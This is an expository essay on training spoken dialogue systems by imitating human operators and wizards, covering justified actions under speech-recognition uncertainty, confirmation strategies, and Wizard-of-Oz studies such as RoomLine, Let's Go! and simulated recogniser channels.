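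value(a) = Σ b(u) · R(u, a)

where the sum runs over everything the caller may have said. Here b(u) is the probability the agent gives to u, and R(u, a) is the reward for doing a if the caller did say u. In a longer call, R also includes whatever the agent can expect to earn on later turns.

An action's outcome does not show whether it was justified. Suppose the recogniser returns "Boston" with probability 0.80, and a clone that samples its actions happens to book Austin. One time in five the caller did want Austin, but the booking was unjustified even then. Asking "Boston, is that right?" would have been justified at 0.80, even if the caller said yes and the question proved unnecessary.

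The system's belief also has to fit its evidence. If a recogniser gives a score of 0.99 to guesses that are right 80% of the time, a system that trusts the score will book at once. That would be the best action if the guess were 99% likely to be right, but it is unjustified because the evidence supports a probability of only 80%, which is too low for booking to be the best action.

### From the operator's choice to the machine's

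The argument against simply copying the operator has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The operator heard the caller and chose the best action for someone who had heard those words.
2. The machine doesn't get the caller's words. It gets the recogniser's output, which usually leaves several possibilities open.
3. The machine's best action depends on how probable each of those possibilities is, given that output.
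4. So the operator's choice alone doesn't give the machine sufficient reason to do the same.

An operator's choice is evidence of what the caller said, so a machine that could see an operator book Boston on the current call would be right to book Boston too. But once the system is running, no operator is on the line, and the machine has only the choices that operators made on earlier calls, after hearing other callers. It can use those choices to interpret the recogniser's output. For example, it might learn that operators booked Boston on 80% of the calls where the log had "Boston", but it still couldn't tell whether the present caller is one of the 80% or one of the 20%.

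Copying the operator is still fine when the same action would be best whatever the caller said, such as asking for a travel date.

Even such an action needs some care in a long call, because the machine's worse hearing also affects later turns. An operator can open with "How can I help you?" because they will understand almost any answer. A machine may do better with "Which city are you flying to?", since the answer will probably be short and come from a known list.

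### Booking at once

At a belief of 0.80, booking at once fails the test, since the threshold in the Boston-Austin example is about 0.967.

An engineer may have some reason not to care whether each booking is justified, as long as the system does well on average. The average score is the expected reward of each action averaged over calls, so a system whose every action is justified has the best average its information allows. A system with some unjustified actions may still do well enough on average that fixing them isn't worth the money.

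But a good average can hide a group of callers the system serves badly. Suppose the recogniser gets the city right 99% of the time for 95% of callers, and 60% of the time for the other 5%, who have an accent it handles poorly. With the same rewards as before, a clone that always books the top city earns 9.7 points per call from the first group and −2 from the second. Its average is 9.1, slightly better than the 9 it would earn by always confirming. If confidence scores distinguish the two groups, a system that books for the first and confirms for the second averages 9.7, and earns 9 instead of −2 per call from the second group.

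If nothing in the recogniser's output distinguishes the groups, the machine's belief in the top city is about 0.97 for everyone, and booking at once is justified. Callers with the accent still get very poor service. The machine's policy is already the best one for the information it has, so the engineer has to give it better information to help them.

### Reading the clone's probabilities as beliefs

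A subtler defence of cloning is that a well-calibrated clone's probabilities show how uncertain it is. In the example, the clone books Boston with probability 0.8 and Austin with probability 0.2, which are exactly the probabilities of the two cities. The engineer could add a rule that the system books only if the clone's top probability is above 0.967, and confirms otherwise. This rule gives the best possible policy in this example.

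The engineer's rule works because every operator who hears "Boston" does the same thing. Suppose instead that when a caller clearly says "Boston", half of all operators ask "What day?" and the other half ask "One way or return?" The clone gives each question a probability of 0.5. Under the rule, it would stop to confirm the city, even though the city is not in doubt and either question would do.

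A low probability for the operator's action can mean that the machine lacks information the operator had, or only that operators' habits differ. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a model that gives a coin a 50% chance of landing heads. That prediction is calibrated whether the coin is fair or is one of two coins with opposite biases that the model can't tell apart.

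Training several clones and checking whether they disagree doesn't solve this, because with enough data they all converge to the same 0.8 and 0.2. Johnson and colleagues found a similar failure when they trained networks to predict how people would label ambiguous pictures. An ensemble of eight networks estimated its squared error at 0.014 on both an ordinary and a harder version of the task, but the actual errors were 0.053 and 0.148, respectively.

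Their own method needs two independent expert responses to the same situation. The model learns to predict the first response, and then to predict the second after seeing the first. If it already knows everything relevant that the experts knew, the first response is no help in predicting the second. The confidence in an action is then

confidence = P(an expert takes this action) ÷ P(an expert takes this action, given that another expert just did)

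For "What day?", both probabilities are 0.5, because one operator's habit doesn't help predict another's. The confidence is 1, so the model isn't missing anything. For booking Boston, the first probability is 0.8. If another operator heard the same call and booked Boston, the caller must have said Boston, so the second probability is 1 and the confidence is 0.8. Johnson and colleagues prove that, for a calibrated model, one minus the average confidence is an upper limit on how often the model does something no expert would have done. Here that limit is 0.2, which is also the actual chance of booking the wrong city.

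On the picture task, their best model estimated its squared error at 0.054 and 0.153, against true values of 0.052 and 0.150. They also tried the method on a small game in which an agent crosses a frozen lake. The experts always knew where the one unsafe patch of ice was, but the model could see it only half the time. Plain imitation would send the model across the lake at random whenever the patch was hidden. With a rule that rejected any path whose confidence was more than 0.05 away from 1, the model crossed when it could see the patch and walked around the lake when it couldn't.

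This could work for phone calls. An engineer could play the same recorded turn to two operators and ask each what they would do next, which is much cheaper than staging new conversations. However, the frozen-lake model could fall back on safe paths it had learned from the experts. In the airline recordings, nobody confirms anything, so the rule would reject both bookings and leave the system with nothing to do. The engineer would have to add the confirmation by hand.

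### "Okay, Boston"

An operator who says "okay, Boston" tells the caller that they were understood. Krahmer, Swerts and Theune describe conversation as a continuous exchange of such cues about the status of the information. They looked for the positive and negative cues that callers give a machine after it checks something with them.

If the machine copies "okay, Boston" at a belief of 0.80, it confirms the city without sufficient grounds. The caller may then stop listening for mistakes and move on to the travel date. A bare "okay" is worse, because a caller who wanted Austin wouldn't hear the wrong city and so couldn't object to it.

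That makes the same words useful as a check, usually called an implicit confirmation. Suppose the system needs to ask for the day anyway and says, "Okay, Boston. What day?" As in the earlier example, the recogniser picks up 80% of objections and reports a false one 5% of the time. Say the system loses 1 point for the needless question that follows a false objection, and 3 points for sorting out a real one.

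- If the city is right, the call earns 10 − 0.05 × 1 = 9.95 points on average.
- If the city is wrong, the call earns 0.8 × 7 − 0.2 × 20 = 1.6 points on average.

At a belief of 0.80, acknowledging the city scores about 8.3 points, less than the 9 for an explicit confirmation. It becomes the better choice at 0.95, where it scores about 9.5. In this example, it is justified for beliefs between roughly 0.89 and 0.998.

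All of this depends on the system acting on the objection. If the system ignores it, "okay, Boston" at 0.80 is worth 4 points, the same as booking without saying anything. The operators in the recordings had heard the city correctly and had little need to listen for objections, so a clone has few examples of how to respond to one. Bohus and Rudnicky (2005), in *Constructing Accurate Beliefs in Spoken Dialog Systems*, trained a model that revises the system's confidence in something it has just confirmed, based on how the caller responds. The model did much better than the hand-written rules that most systems used.

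The clone may also take its own "okay, Boston" as proof of the city, which is the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues describe. According to *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022), the effect should be large when the expert's choices follow rigidly from the hidden fact and everything else the learner observes is noisy. Acknowledgements followed by badly recognised replies fit this description well. To train the delusion away, Ortega and colleagues have an expert label the learner's own turns, much as in DAgger. Recordings can't provide these labels, because once the learner says something different from the operator, the rest of the recording no longer matches the conversation. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) suggests first learning the structure of the task from recordings, which takes most of the data, then removing the delusion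 with a smaller amount of training on the correct distribution.

### Asking for a repeat

A machine can't always safely copy an operator's request to repeat something, even though the request seems cautious. An operator who half-hears the city and asks again will usually hear it properly the second time, while the machine gets a second output from the same recogniser. If both outputs are "Boston" and the errors are independent, the probability the machine assigns to Boston rises from 0.80 to 0.64 ÷ 0.68, or about 0.94, which is still too low to book. A single yes-or-no question would have confirmed the city.

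A repeat can fail to correct a recognition error. *Proactive for Uncertainty* (2026) describes a system that asks about the parts of a transcript it is unsure of. A few rounds of questions reduced the word error rate from 41.0% to 2.4% on a sentence about loan ratios, in which the recogniser had turned "gradation" into "radiation". In another conversation, the user spelled out "D-U-N-Z-O", but the system still ended up with "Zoe".

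*Ask, Don't Guess* (2026) includes cases where the recogniser also garbled the repetition. In one, the system asked a speaker what came before "so we". The speaker said "For I yeah the whistle", and the recogniser returned "For hell yeah, the whistle." A person would probably have asked again or let it go, but the system put "The whistle" back into the transcript much as before.

Operators who hear the caller also ask for repeats at the wrong times for a machine. They ask when the caller mumbles or a lorry goes past. A recogniser can fail on a sentence that any person would understand, and there the recordings show the operator carrying on.

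### The RoomLine experiment

RoomLine was a telephone system for booking conference rooms at Carnegie Mellon University, with live schedules for 13 rooms in two buildings. Bohus and Rudnicky used it in *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That!* (2005) to study what a system should do after a non-understanding, when it has no usable interpretation of what the caller said.

The researchers recruited 46 people, mostly students and staff, 12 of whom were not native speakers of North American English. Each had 40 minutes to attempt up to ten bookings, shown as pictures to avoid suggesting any wording. The recogniser got 19.6% of words wrong for native speakers and 39.5% for the others.

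RoomLine had ten ways to respond to a non-understanding. It could ask the caller to repeat or rephrase, ask its own question again, explain what the caller could say, stay silent, or move on to a different question. The rest were variations on these. For half of the participants, the system picked a response at random. For the other half, a hidden wizard had only one or two seconds to pick one. The wizard was Bohus, who knew the system very well. He heard the caller live and also saw the recogniser's output, its confidence score and the system's interpretation of the words. Everything else ran automatically in both groups.

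Non-native speakers completed 57.4% of their bookings when the wizard chose, compared with 31.6% under random choice. Native speakers completed 85.2% in both groups. Bohus and Rudnicky think the wizard helped only the non-native speakers because it's easier to improve a poor result than a good one.

A gain of 26 percentage points is large, but the evidence for it is weak. *Error Awareness and Recovery in Conversational Spoken Language Interfaces*, Bohus's doctoral thesis (2007), reports that each group contained only six non-native speakers. One or two people with unusually clear or unclear speech could account for much of the difference. The non-native speakers' average satisfaction was the same in both groups, at 2.67 out of 7. However, the recogniser made fewer errors on what they said after the wizard's choices (46.4% of words against 55.7%), as one would expect if the choices were better.

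Bohus and Rudnicky acknowledged that the audio gave the wizard an advantage. They wanted to find out whether a better way of choosing among the ten responses existed, not to prove that the system could learn or carry out the wizard's way. A wizard without audio might have done no better than chance simply because choosing in two seconds from a screen is too hard. The same result from a wizard with audio would have been a real reason to doubt that any better way existed.

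This is a good reason for the design, but it also limits how the result can be used. The experiment supports the claim that the wizard's choices suited someone who could hear the caller, but it doesn't show whether a system with only the recogniser's output should make the same choices. Bohus notes in his thesis that the experiment didn't include a wizard restricted to the system's own information, which would have been a useful further comparison.

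The wizard most often asked for a repeat. This led to a correctly understood next turn 53.0% of the time, compared with 33.7% when the system asked for repeats at random. Asking for a repeat was the only one of the ten responses whose success rate clearly differed between the two groups.

The likely reason is that the wizard could hear why the system had failed. If a door slam ruins one recording, repeating the request has a good chance of working. But RoomLine's grammar contained "cancel reservation" and "delete reservation" and not "erase reservation", so a caller who said "erase reservation" would not be understood, however clearly they repeated it. By the researchers' count, recognition errors caused 62% of non-understandings, and most of the rest came from requests that the system had no words or no function for.

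The screen helped too, because the wizard, unlike the machine, could compare it with what he heard. RoomLine discarded any interpretation with a low confidence score, and about 17% of its non-understandings were correct interpretations it had discarded. Someone who hears "Thursday morning" and sees the same words on the screen can tell that the recogniser got this caller's words right and may well do so again.

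Suppose noise causes half of all non-understandings and unknown wording causes the other half, and a repeat works 54% of the time after noise and 14% of the time after unknown wording. These numbers are made up but close to the real ones. If the system asks for repeats at random, they work 34% of the time. If a wizard who hears the cause asks only after noise, they work 54% of the time. If nothing in the recogniser's output reveals the cause, a clone trained on the wizard's choices asks as often as the wizard, half of the time, but regardless of the cause. Its repeats therefore work 34% of the time, the same as asking at random.

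The example also shows why an engineer shouldn't expect a machine to achieve the 53.0% success rate, which comes from situations that the wizard selected by ear.

### Moving on

When RoomLine couldn't make out an answer and chose among ten responses at random, moving on had the highest success rate. For example, it would drop the question "Would you like a small room or a large one?" and offer a particular room for 20 people. After moving on, it correctly understood the next turn 64.4% of the time. Help messages came close, and with this amount of data the difference may be chance. Skantze's human operators in *Exploring non-understanding recovery* often did something similar to moving on.

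The definition of a justified action demands no more of a machine than of a person. People act on partial understanding all the time, and conversations would be unbearable if they didn't. What a person half-heard is also a belief state, and acting on it can be justified. But a person on a crackling line who is 80% sure of the city should confirm it, just as the machine should, if a wrong booking is as bad as in the example.

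Problems arise when the machine copies an action that suited the operator's partial understanding of the call. Suppose an operator misses the city but hears "Friday morning", asks how many people are travelling, and plans to come back to the city later. The operator knows that the city is missing. On the same call, the recogniser may have wrongly filled the gap with "Austin" at fairly high confidence. If the machine then asks how many people are travelling, it moves on with an undetected error and no plan to come back to the city.

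RoomLine's way of moving on avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on the answer that the system missed. A caller who wanted a small room can turn down the large one. The 64.4% also comes from the system's own random trials, with no human operator listening, so it's evidence about what works for a machine that has missed an answer.

The success rate probably makes moving on look better than it is, because it only measures whether the system understood the next turn. Bohus points out that moving on doesn't solve the original problem and that the new route through the conversation may take longer. The strategy was also available only at points where the conversation had another route to the same goal. In Bohus and Rudnicky's data, misunderstandings reduced the chance of a successful booking about 2.2 times as much as non-understandings did, so a system that moves on too readily could end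 up making the more damaging error.

### Learning from the machine's own attempts

Bohus and Rudnicky did go on to train a policy, but they didn't train it to copy the wizard. For each of the ten responses, they built a model that predicts whether the system will understand the caller's next turn. The inputs were all things the system itself could measure, such as the number of words recognised, the noise level, how well the words fitted the grammar, and how the conversation had gone so far. The system then picks the response with the highest value of

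P(success) × value of success + P(failure) × value of failure

This is the definition of a justified action, applied one turn ahead.

They trained these models only on the conversations with random choice because they worried that the wizard might have avoided certain responses in certain situations. If he never asked for a repeat after a long utterance, for instance, the data would contain no information about how well that works.

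A second reason, which seems at least as important, is that the wizard chose by ear even in situations where he used every response. A model trained on his conversations might learn that asking for a repeat succeeds 53% of the time after a short utterance, when it succeeded that often because he asked only after hearing a door slam. Random choice removes this problem because the system's choice is then unrelated to the hidden cause of the failure. A response's success rate for a given set of measurements is therefore an unbiased estimate of the rate the machine would get by choosing that response itself.

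The dataset was small, with between 46 and 90 examples for each response. Five of the ten models predicted better than always guessing the more common outcome. The best of them, for asking the same question again, reduced the error from 49.2% to 32.8%. Asking for a repeat was the one response where hearing the caller had clearly helped the wizard, but the machine's measurements did not improve predictions for it. That model had an error of 33.7%, the same as guessing.

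Bohus and Rudnicky couldn't run the new policy with callers, so they looked at the occasions when the wizard chose what the policy would have chosen. The success rate on those occasions was 69.8%, compared with 50.1% for all of the wizard's choices. The policy couldn't choose to move on in this comparison, and without that option the wizard's rate was 46.6%. This is weak evidence, as they acknowledged, because the occasions when the two agreed may have been the easy ones. The wizard's choices on those occasions also depended on what he could hear.

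A proper test followed in 2006 on Let's Go!, a system that gave Pittsburgh bus times at night, after the human operators had gone home. For two weeks, the system chose responses at random within a set of common-sense rules, such as not asking for a repeat more than twice in a row. Over the next six weeks, it learned which responses to choose. Each morning, someone spent about half an hour marking which attempts had worked, and the system used updated models the following night.

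The system chose the response with the highest plausible success rate so that it would keep learning about responses it had seldom tried. Suppose it estimated that asking for a rephrase works 40% of the time, give or take 5 points, and that asking for a shorter answer works 30% of the time, give or take 20. It would ask for a shorter answer, because that might work up to 50% of the time, compared with at most 45% for a rephrase. The margin would shrink as the system gathered evidence, and it would stop asking for shorter answers if that really worked less often.

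The system understood the next turn after 34.2% of non-understandings in the first two weeks and 38.9% in the last two. Bohus gives this as a relative improvement of 13.6%, while *Online supervised learning of non-understanding recovery policies* (Bohus, Langner and colleagues, 2006) gives 12.5%. Most of the improvement came within ten days, or about 500 calls. The gain is modest, and a change in the callers could account for some of it, because the two periods came one after the other. But the starting figure is, if anything, too high, since Bohus left out 27 early calls that went particularly badly. Because he measured understanding of the next turn, the experiment doesn't show whether more callers found their bus.

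The learned policy moved on more often than before, and it also told callers what they could say more often. It asked for repeats less often, although that had been the wizard's favourite response on RoomLine. By the end the system had 653 examples of asking for a repeat, but Bohus still found no measurement that predicted when it would work. He suggests there may have been too few examples. That doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because 637 examples of asking for a shorter answer were enough to find four useful predictors. It's more likely that much of what makes a repeat worth asking for was in the sound of the call, which the wizard could hear.

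## Wizards who read recogniser output

An operator who hears the caller may act in ways that don't suit the machine. One remedy is to use a restricted wizard, an operator who sits in another room and reads a speech recogniser's output instead of hearing the caller. The wizard then has to act on roughly the same evidence as the machine.

In theory this closes the imitation gap. A restricted wizard responds to the recogniser's output o, which the machine also has, so the clone converges to

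clone(a | o) = wizard(a | o)

and there is nothing left to average. In the Boston-Austin example, a wizard who reads "Boston" and knows that the recogniser gets one city in five wrong should confirm the city. The recordings are then full of confirmations, and a clone of this wizard earns 9 points per call, the same as the wizard. The clones of a hearing operator earned 0.4 or 4.

### Why researchers thought it wouldn't work

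Fraser and Gilbert doubted in 1991 that a wizard could read recogniser output fast enough. According to *Exploring non-understanding recovery*, they also thought recognition was so poor that it would constrain the dialogue too much.

The alternatives also had problems. A wizard who hears the caller can pretend to mishear, but *Design by simulation*, a section of the 1997 EAGLES handbook on spoken language systems, calls it "almost impossible" to fail at random on 5% of the words a system is supposed to know. Imitating a recogniser that adapts to the speaker and improves during the call would be harder still. Distorting the caller's voice would spare the wizard from inventing errors, but the already busy wizard would have to make sense of bad audio. A current recogniser is unsuitable, however, if a team wants to find out how people will talk to a better system in five years' time.

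The handbook also mentions that if the wizard could type the caller's words fast enough, a program could add errors at whatever rate the experimenter wanted. Nobody can type that fast while also running a conversation, so later teams hired a typist.

### The simulated channel

Stuttle, Williams and Young described the most careful version in 2004, in *A Framework for Dialogue Data Collection with a Simulated ASR Channel*. They wanted data for machine learning, but ordinary calls contain hardly any recognition errors. Logs of an existing system record only the actions that its fixed policy takes, so they don't show what other actions would have led to. A system that acts at random would cover more actions, but most of its conversations would be nonsense. Two people talking through a simulated recogniser would choose sensible actions and vary them.

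Simulating a recogniser instead of using a real one let the researchers set the error rate, which is useful because nobody knows in advance how well the finished system will recognise speech. It also saved them from building a recogniser for every new subject.

The caller and the wizard sat in different rooms and didn't meet beforehand. The researchers told both of them that the caller was speaking to a recogniser, whose best guess would appear on the wizard's screen. In fact the caller was speaking to a typist. A turn went as follows:

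1. The caller speaks. A program called an end-pointer uses the loudness of the signal to find where the utterance starts and stops, and passes that stretch to the typist. The wizard hears only a ticking sound.
2. The typist types what the caller said, replaying it if necessary, while both caller and wizard hear the ticking.
3. A spell-checker replaces misspelt words, and words outside the system's vocabulary, with similar-sounding words from the vocabulary.
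4. A confusion program corrupts the text, which takes one or two seconds.
5. The corrupted text appears on the wizard's screen and the ticking stops. The wizard answers aloud, and the caller hears the answer directly.

The caller could interrupt the wizard, but the wizard couldn't interrupt the caller, which was the normal arrangement in telephone systems.

The confusion program works with phones, the sounds that make up words. It looks up the typed words in a pronunciation dictionary, then swaps or drops phones according to a table of how often a recogniser mistakes each phone for another. The researchers estimated this table from TIMIT, a collection of recordings with phone-by-phone transcriptions. The program then searches for words that match the altered sounds, preferring sequences that are probable according to a language model, which scores how well each word follows the one before.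 Such a program could turn "a flight to Boston" into "a flight to Austin", because "Boston" without its first sound is "Austin" and either city can follow "a flight to".

The search produces an N-best list. To raise the error rate, the experimenter can allow more substitutes for each phone, change the relative weight of the confusion table and the language model, or pick a sentence from further down the list. But giving the language model too little weight defeats the purpose, because the program then writes "weigh two" for "way to", which counts as two wrong words although a person can easily understand it.

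### How close the errors came to real ones

Simulating a recogniser's error rate is fairly easy. In *Speech recognition simulation and its application for Wizard-of-Oz experiments*, Trutnev, Ronzenknop and Rajman tried a program that randomly keeps, replaces or deletes each word in a sentence, or inserts a new one. They compared it with a commercial recogniser on 137 German sentences under 21 noise conditions, and the word scores differed by an average of 1.54%. But they point out that the program doesn't produce the same sentences as a real recogniser. Another project used a cruder method, putting an X in front of a sixth, a quarter or a third of the words to make them unrecognisable.

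Stuttle and colleagues used a better test, which was how much the errors damage the meaning. They took requests from a standard collection of air-travel queries and made three corrupted versions:

- A real recogniser transcribed the recordings with various amounts of car noise added.
- The confusion program corrupted the correct text.
- A naive program deleted, inserted and replaced words at random, at the same overall rate as the real recogniser.

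A language-understanding program then extracted the details of each request, such as the destination. The researchers scored it on how many of the details it found and how many of its extractions were correct.

With real errors, this score fell steadily as the word error rate rose. With naive errors, it was much lower at the same word error rate and fell faster. With errors from the confusion program, it fell at about the same rate as with real errors and stayed slightly higher. Stuttle and colleagues suggest that the naive program does too much damage because it places each error independently of the surrounding words. Ten errors spread across ten requests may spoil all of them, but ten errors bunched in three of those requests leave the other seven intact.

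The simulated errors did about as much harm as real ones, or slightly less, but the test doesn't cover everything that matters to a wizard. The confusion program works from typed text, so a caller with a strong accent or a bad line gets no more errors than anyone else. When a caller repeats a sentence, the typist types the same words and the program can pick a different item from its list, whereas a real recogniser is more likely to make the same error twice. Wizards in the simulated channel may therefore learn that asking for a repeat works better than it would with a real recogniser.

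### What wizards and callers did

Williams and Young used this set-up to record 144 dialogues, which they analysed in *Characterizing Task-Oriented Dialog using a Simulated ASR Channel* (2004). The wizard had detailed information about a fictitious town, and the caller had a task such as finding a hotel or planning a day out. Twelve wizards each served three callers, who attempted four tasks each.

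| Target error level | Words wrong per turn | Dialogues | Tasks completed in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 24 | 83% |
| Low | 32% | 48 | 83% |
| Medium | 46% | 48 | 77% |
| High | 63% | 24 | 42% |

Callers completed as many tasks when nearly a third of the words were wrong as when none were. At the highest error level, where the wizards understood only about 35% of turns correctly, callers still completed two tasks in five. Williams and Young attribute these results to the wizards' skill at making sense of the text and anticipating which question a caller was likely to ask next.

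Wizards accepted a wrong interpretation in 5 to 15% of turns at the low and medium error levels, and in 30% at the high level. As errors increased, they spent more of their turns checking and repairing, and kept those turns shorter.

When wizards knew something had gone wrong, they sometimes worked on the problem itself, by asking for a repeat or checking what the caller meant, and sometimes asked a new question about the task. At the medium error level, the task questions led to significantly more full understanding on the next turn. At the high level, they led to significantly more misunderstandings, and wizards noticed fewer problems. A specific question gives the wizard an idea of what the answer will be, which presumably helps when half the words are right but makes it easier to read an answer into the text when most of them are wrong.

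This is a problem for anyone who wants to train a clone to imitate the wizards. An action that was a good choice with one recogniser was risky with another, so a clone trained at the medium error level could do harm in a system that gets 63% of words wrong. A clone trained on all four levels together would learn a blend of what wizards did at each, unless its input indicates how bad recognition is on the current call. Because the error rate is adjustable, an engineer who knows the final system's rate can record more dialogues at that level.

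When a wizard misunderstood callers and carried on, they explicitly signalled a problem in at most about a fifth of turns. They usually made another request instead. The wizards, who could see the recognised text, consistently rated recognition lower than the callers did.

This changes the earlier calculation for "Okay, Boston. What day?", which assumed that callers always object to a wrong city. If they object only 20% of the time, the system discovers about 20% of its errors instead of 80%, counting the recogniser's false alarms. At a belief of 0.80, the implicit confirmation is worth about 5 points instead of 8.3, and it beats an explicit confirmation only when the belief exceeds about 0.96. Callers may well object more often when they hear the wrong city by name than they did in these looser conversations, but a designer should measure that before relying on it.

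### Skantze's experiment

Skantze had already tried a real recogniser, in *Exploring Human Error Handling Strategies* (2003). He dealt with the practical difficulties partly by not making the wizard pose as a computer. A wizard who does so must be fast and consistent, and needs instructions for every degree of garbling, which are hard to write in advance. Skantze wanted to see what people would do without instructions, so he told callers that a person was reading the recogniser's output and chose operators with no background in designing dialogue systems.

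Eight pairs of native Swedish speakers took part, each with one caller and one operator. The caller had to get from one department to another on a simulated campus but could see only a small area around their position. The operator could see the whole map but not the caller's position, and had to work it out from the caller's descriptions. The caller's map turned as they moved, so "north" or "up" didn't help and they had to talk about trees and wooden houses. The operator spoke freely through a vocoder, which distorted the voice so much that callers couldn't tell whether it was a man's or a woman's.

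Each pair did five scenarios, giving 40 dialogues and 736 caller utterances. The recogniser got about 42% of the words wrong, largely because its language model was trained on only 250 sentences. Skantze notes that with better recognition he would have had too few non-understandings to analyse. The pairs still solved 80% of the scenarios within the ten-minute limit.

Skantze's operators rarely misunderstood an utterance. They fully understood more than half, and when they didn't, they nearly always knew it. They did better than Williams and Young's wizards did at a similar error rate. The two studies judged misunderstandings slightly differently, but two other differences may matter more. Grey shading showed Skantze's operators which words had low confidence, while Williams and Young's wizards had only the text. Skantze's poorly trained recogniser also produced visible gibberish, such as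 "eleven come to a wooden building twenty nineteen". A modern recogniser is more likely to produce a fluent but wrong sentence, which gives an operator much less reason to be suspicious.

After a non-understanding, operators responded in three ways, each about a third of the time:

- *Signalling trouble.* A caller said "that's right", the screen showed "west with", and the operator asked for a repeat. The caller said it again and the screen showed "that there with". The recogniser's language model didn't cover the phrase, so repeating it was no help.
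- *Giving a new instruction.* A caller asked "past the wooden house?", which came out as "street that there house". The operator told the caller to walk around the wooden house. The map had only a few wooden houses, so a caller who was somewhere else would probably have noticed.
- *Asking a question about the task.* A caller said they were passing the wooden house, which came out as "yes crossing address now". The operator asked whether they could see a restaurant sign.

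Understanding was significantly better than usual only after the task questions, which were followed by fewer non-understandings and more partial understandings. Skantze's 2003 paper and his later thesis chapter give different test statistics, but the result is significant in both.

Task questions worked even though they got longer answers, with a median of 8 words compared with 4 after a signal of trouble and 5 after a new instruction. Skantze's explanation is that people answer such questions in words the recogniser's language model covers, and that the operator can interpret even a bad transcript because they know the question.

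Skantze also found that callers rated their own performance lower when they took longer and when the operator signalled non-understanding more often. Neither the word error rate nor the total number of non-understandings made a detectable difference. In interviews, callers said they had been understood almost all the time. He concludes that the signal itself frustrates people, because new instructions didn't improve understanding either, yet didn't lower the ratings.

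Both findings are weaker because the operators chose their own responses. An operator who has some idea of where the caller is can ask about a restaurant sign, but one who has no idea may have to ask for a repeat. So the task questions may have come at easier moments, and the signals of trouble in conversations that were already going badly. The 40 dialogues also came from only eight pairs, who differed greatly. RoomLine's results make the first finding more credible, because moving on worked best there when the system chose its responses at random.

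Later summaries of these results are inexact. Williams and Young write that the most successful strategy in Skantze's study was most like giving information, but Skantze's data show improvement only after questions, not after new instructions. Levin and Passonneau correctly report that task questions did best in Skantze's study, and say the same of Williams and Young's. They suggest that systems that imitate wizards in this way will succeed more often and satisfy callers more. They leave out the high error level, where task questions increased misunderstandings.

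Whether a system can avoid admitting that it didn't understand also depends on the task. Skantze expects that it may have to admit this when it needs a particular piece of information in specific words. An airline's system, for example, can't make up for a missed booking reference by asking about something else. Skantze cites experiments by Schlangen and Fernández, who put bursts of noise into conversations between pairs of people. With the same amount of noise, people asked for clarification much more often when dictating than when solving a problem together.

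### What the wizard can still do that the machine can't

A restricted wizard receives the same text as a machine but may infer more from it. Skantze's operator turned "street that there house" into a useful instruction by combining one word with the map, the previous instruction and some idea of how people walk around a campus. Skantze asked whether a dialogue system could do this, since it would need robust language understanding, good error detection and a model of the surroundings.

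If the clone can't follow the wizard's reasoning, it faces the averaging problem again. For example, if operators give a new instruction after a third of garbled replies, the clone might also give one a third of the time, whether or not the text supports it. This version of the problem can be fixed, though, because everything the operator used is either in the log or general knowledge, so more data or a better model can bring the clone closer to the wizard. Large language models also have much of the general knowledge that dialogue systems lacked in 2003, so the mismatch in reasoning should be smaller now.

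Rieser, Kruijff-Korbayová and Lemon (2005) encountered several of these mismatches in *A Corpus Collection and Annotation Framework for Learning Multimodal Clarification Strategies*. They recorded wizards acting as a music player in a car, and wanted each wizard to have only the information the system would have. A typist transcribed the driver's words, and a program then deleted some of them. It left 60% of utterances intact and removed a fifth of the words from another 20% and half from the rest. "Add track 'Tonight' to this list" might reach the wizard as "track 'Tonight' to this".

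Most people can guess what that driver wants. The researchers acknowledged that real recognition errors are more severe than these deletions, and that wizards can interpret damaged text better than a system's parser can. A wizard who sensibly adds the track without asking sets a bad example for a system that can't reconstruct the request. The researchers concluded that a strategy learned only by copying such wizards would be "sub-optimal", and planned to improve it with rewards.

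### Slow readers

Fraser and Gilbert were wrong that people couldn't hold a conversation this way, but right that it would be hard. In Stuttle and colleagues' set-up, callers spoke 10 to 12 words at a time on average, and the typist usually finished a few seconds after they stopped. The confusion program then ran, and the wizard had to read the result and perhaps look something up, so the reply came much later than a computer's would have.

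Faster recognition hasn't solved the problem of slow replies. *Users and Wizards in Conversations* (Miniota, Torubarova and Pereira, 2026) reports on 75 short conversations about ethical dilemmas in which five novice wizards controlled a talking robot head. In one condition, the wizards used a screen and buttons, with video of the other person and automatic transcripts to read. In another, they had the same screen and buttons but could also hear the person. In a third, they used a virtual-reality headset and spoke with their own voices. The silences were longest when the wizards had to read. In everyday conversation, people typically reply within about 200 milliseconds.

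Delay affects copying because it changes what the wizard chooses to do. All of Rieser and colleagues' wizards said afterwards that they had adapted to the slow channel by asking shorter questions and sometimes not asking at all. In the Boston-Austin example, booking at once at a belief of 0.80 earns 4 points, and confirming earns 10 minus the penalty for asking. If a slow channel raises that penalty above 6 points in lost time and patience, the wizard is right to book at once. A clone of this wizard would also book at once, although the machine's penalty for asking is only 1 point.

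Wizards also need practice. Stuttle and colleagues found that wizards became much more comfortable with the interface over their first three or four dialogues. Each of Williams and Young's wizards did twelve, so up to a third of those dialogues were recorded while the wizard was still learning. Skantze's operators did only five each. Non-understandings became less frequent over those five, though he couldn't tell whether the operators or the callers had improved.

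### Scores that the wizard can't use

Restricting wizards to recogniser output goes too far in one respect, because the machine has information that they can't take in, such as exact confidence scores and alternative guesses. A clone can still copy the wizard by ignoring these extra inputs, but the wizard's lack of them limits how good the copy can be.

Hiding the recogniser's score from the wizard sometimes makes little difference. In the earlier example, where the score is 98% on some calls and 53% on others, a wizard who can't see it should always confirm, which earns about 0.2 points less than the best policy.

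The harm is greater when the right answer is never at the top of the list. In the earlier example, where Boston came second to Austin and then to Houston, the machine could assign Boston a probability of about 97%. A wizard who sees only the top guesses has no reason to think of Boston. The wizard will probably ask a third time, and so will the clone, even though the machine already has the answer.

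The wizard also has to guess how far to trust the recogniser's text. If the recogniser is right 80% of the time, a wizard who thinks it is nearly always right will book a flight to Boston without confirming the city. A system trained to imitate this wizard will copy the mistake exactly, because it has the same evidence the wizard had. Laboratory studies give wizards little reason to be careful, since their errors have no real consequences. In Williams and Young's dialogues, callers never found out whether the wizard's information was correct.

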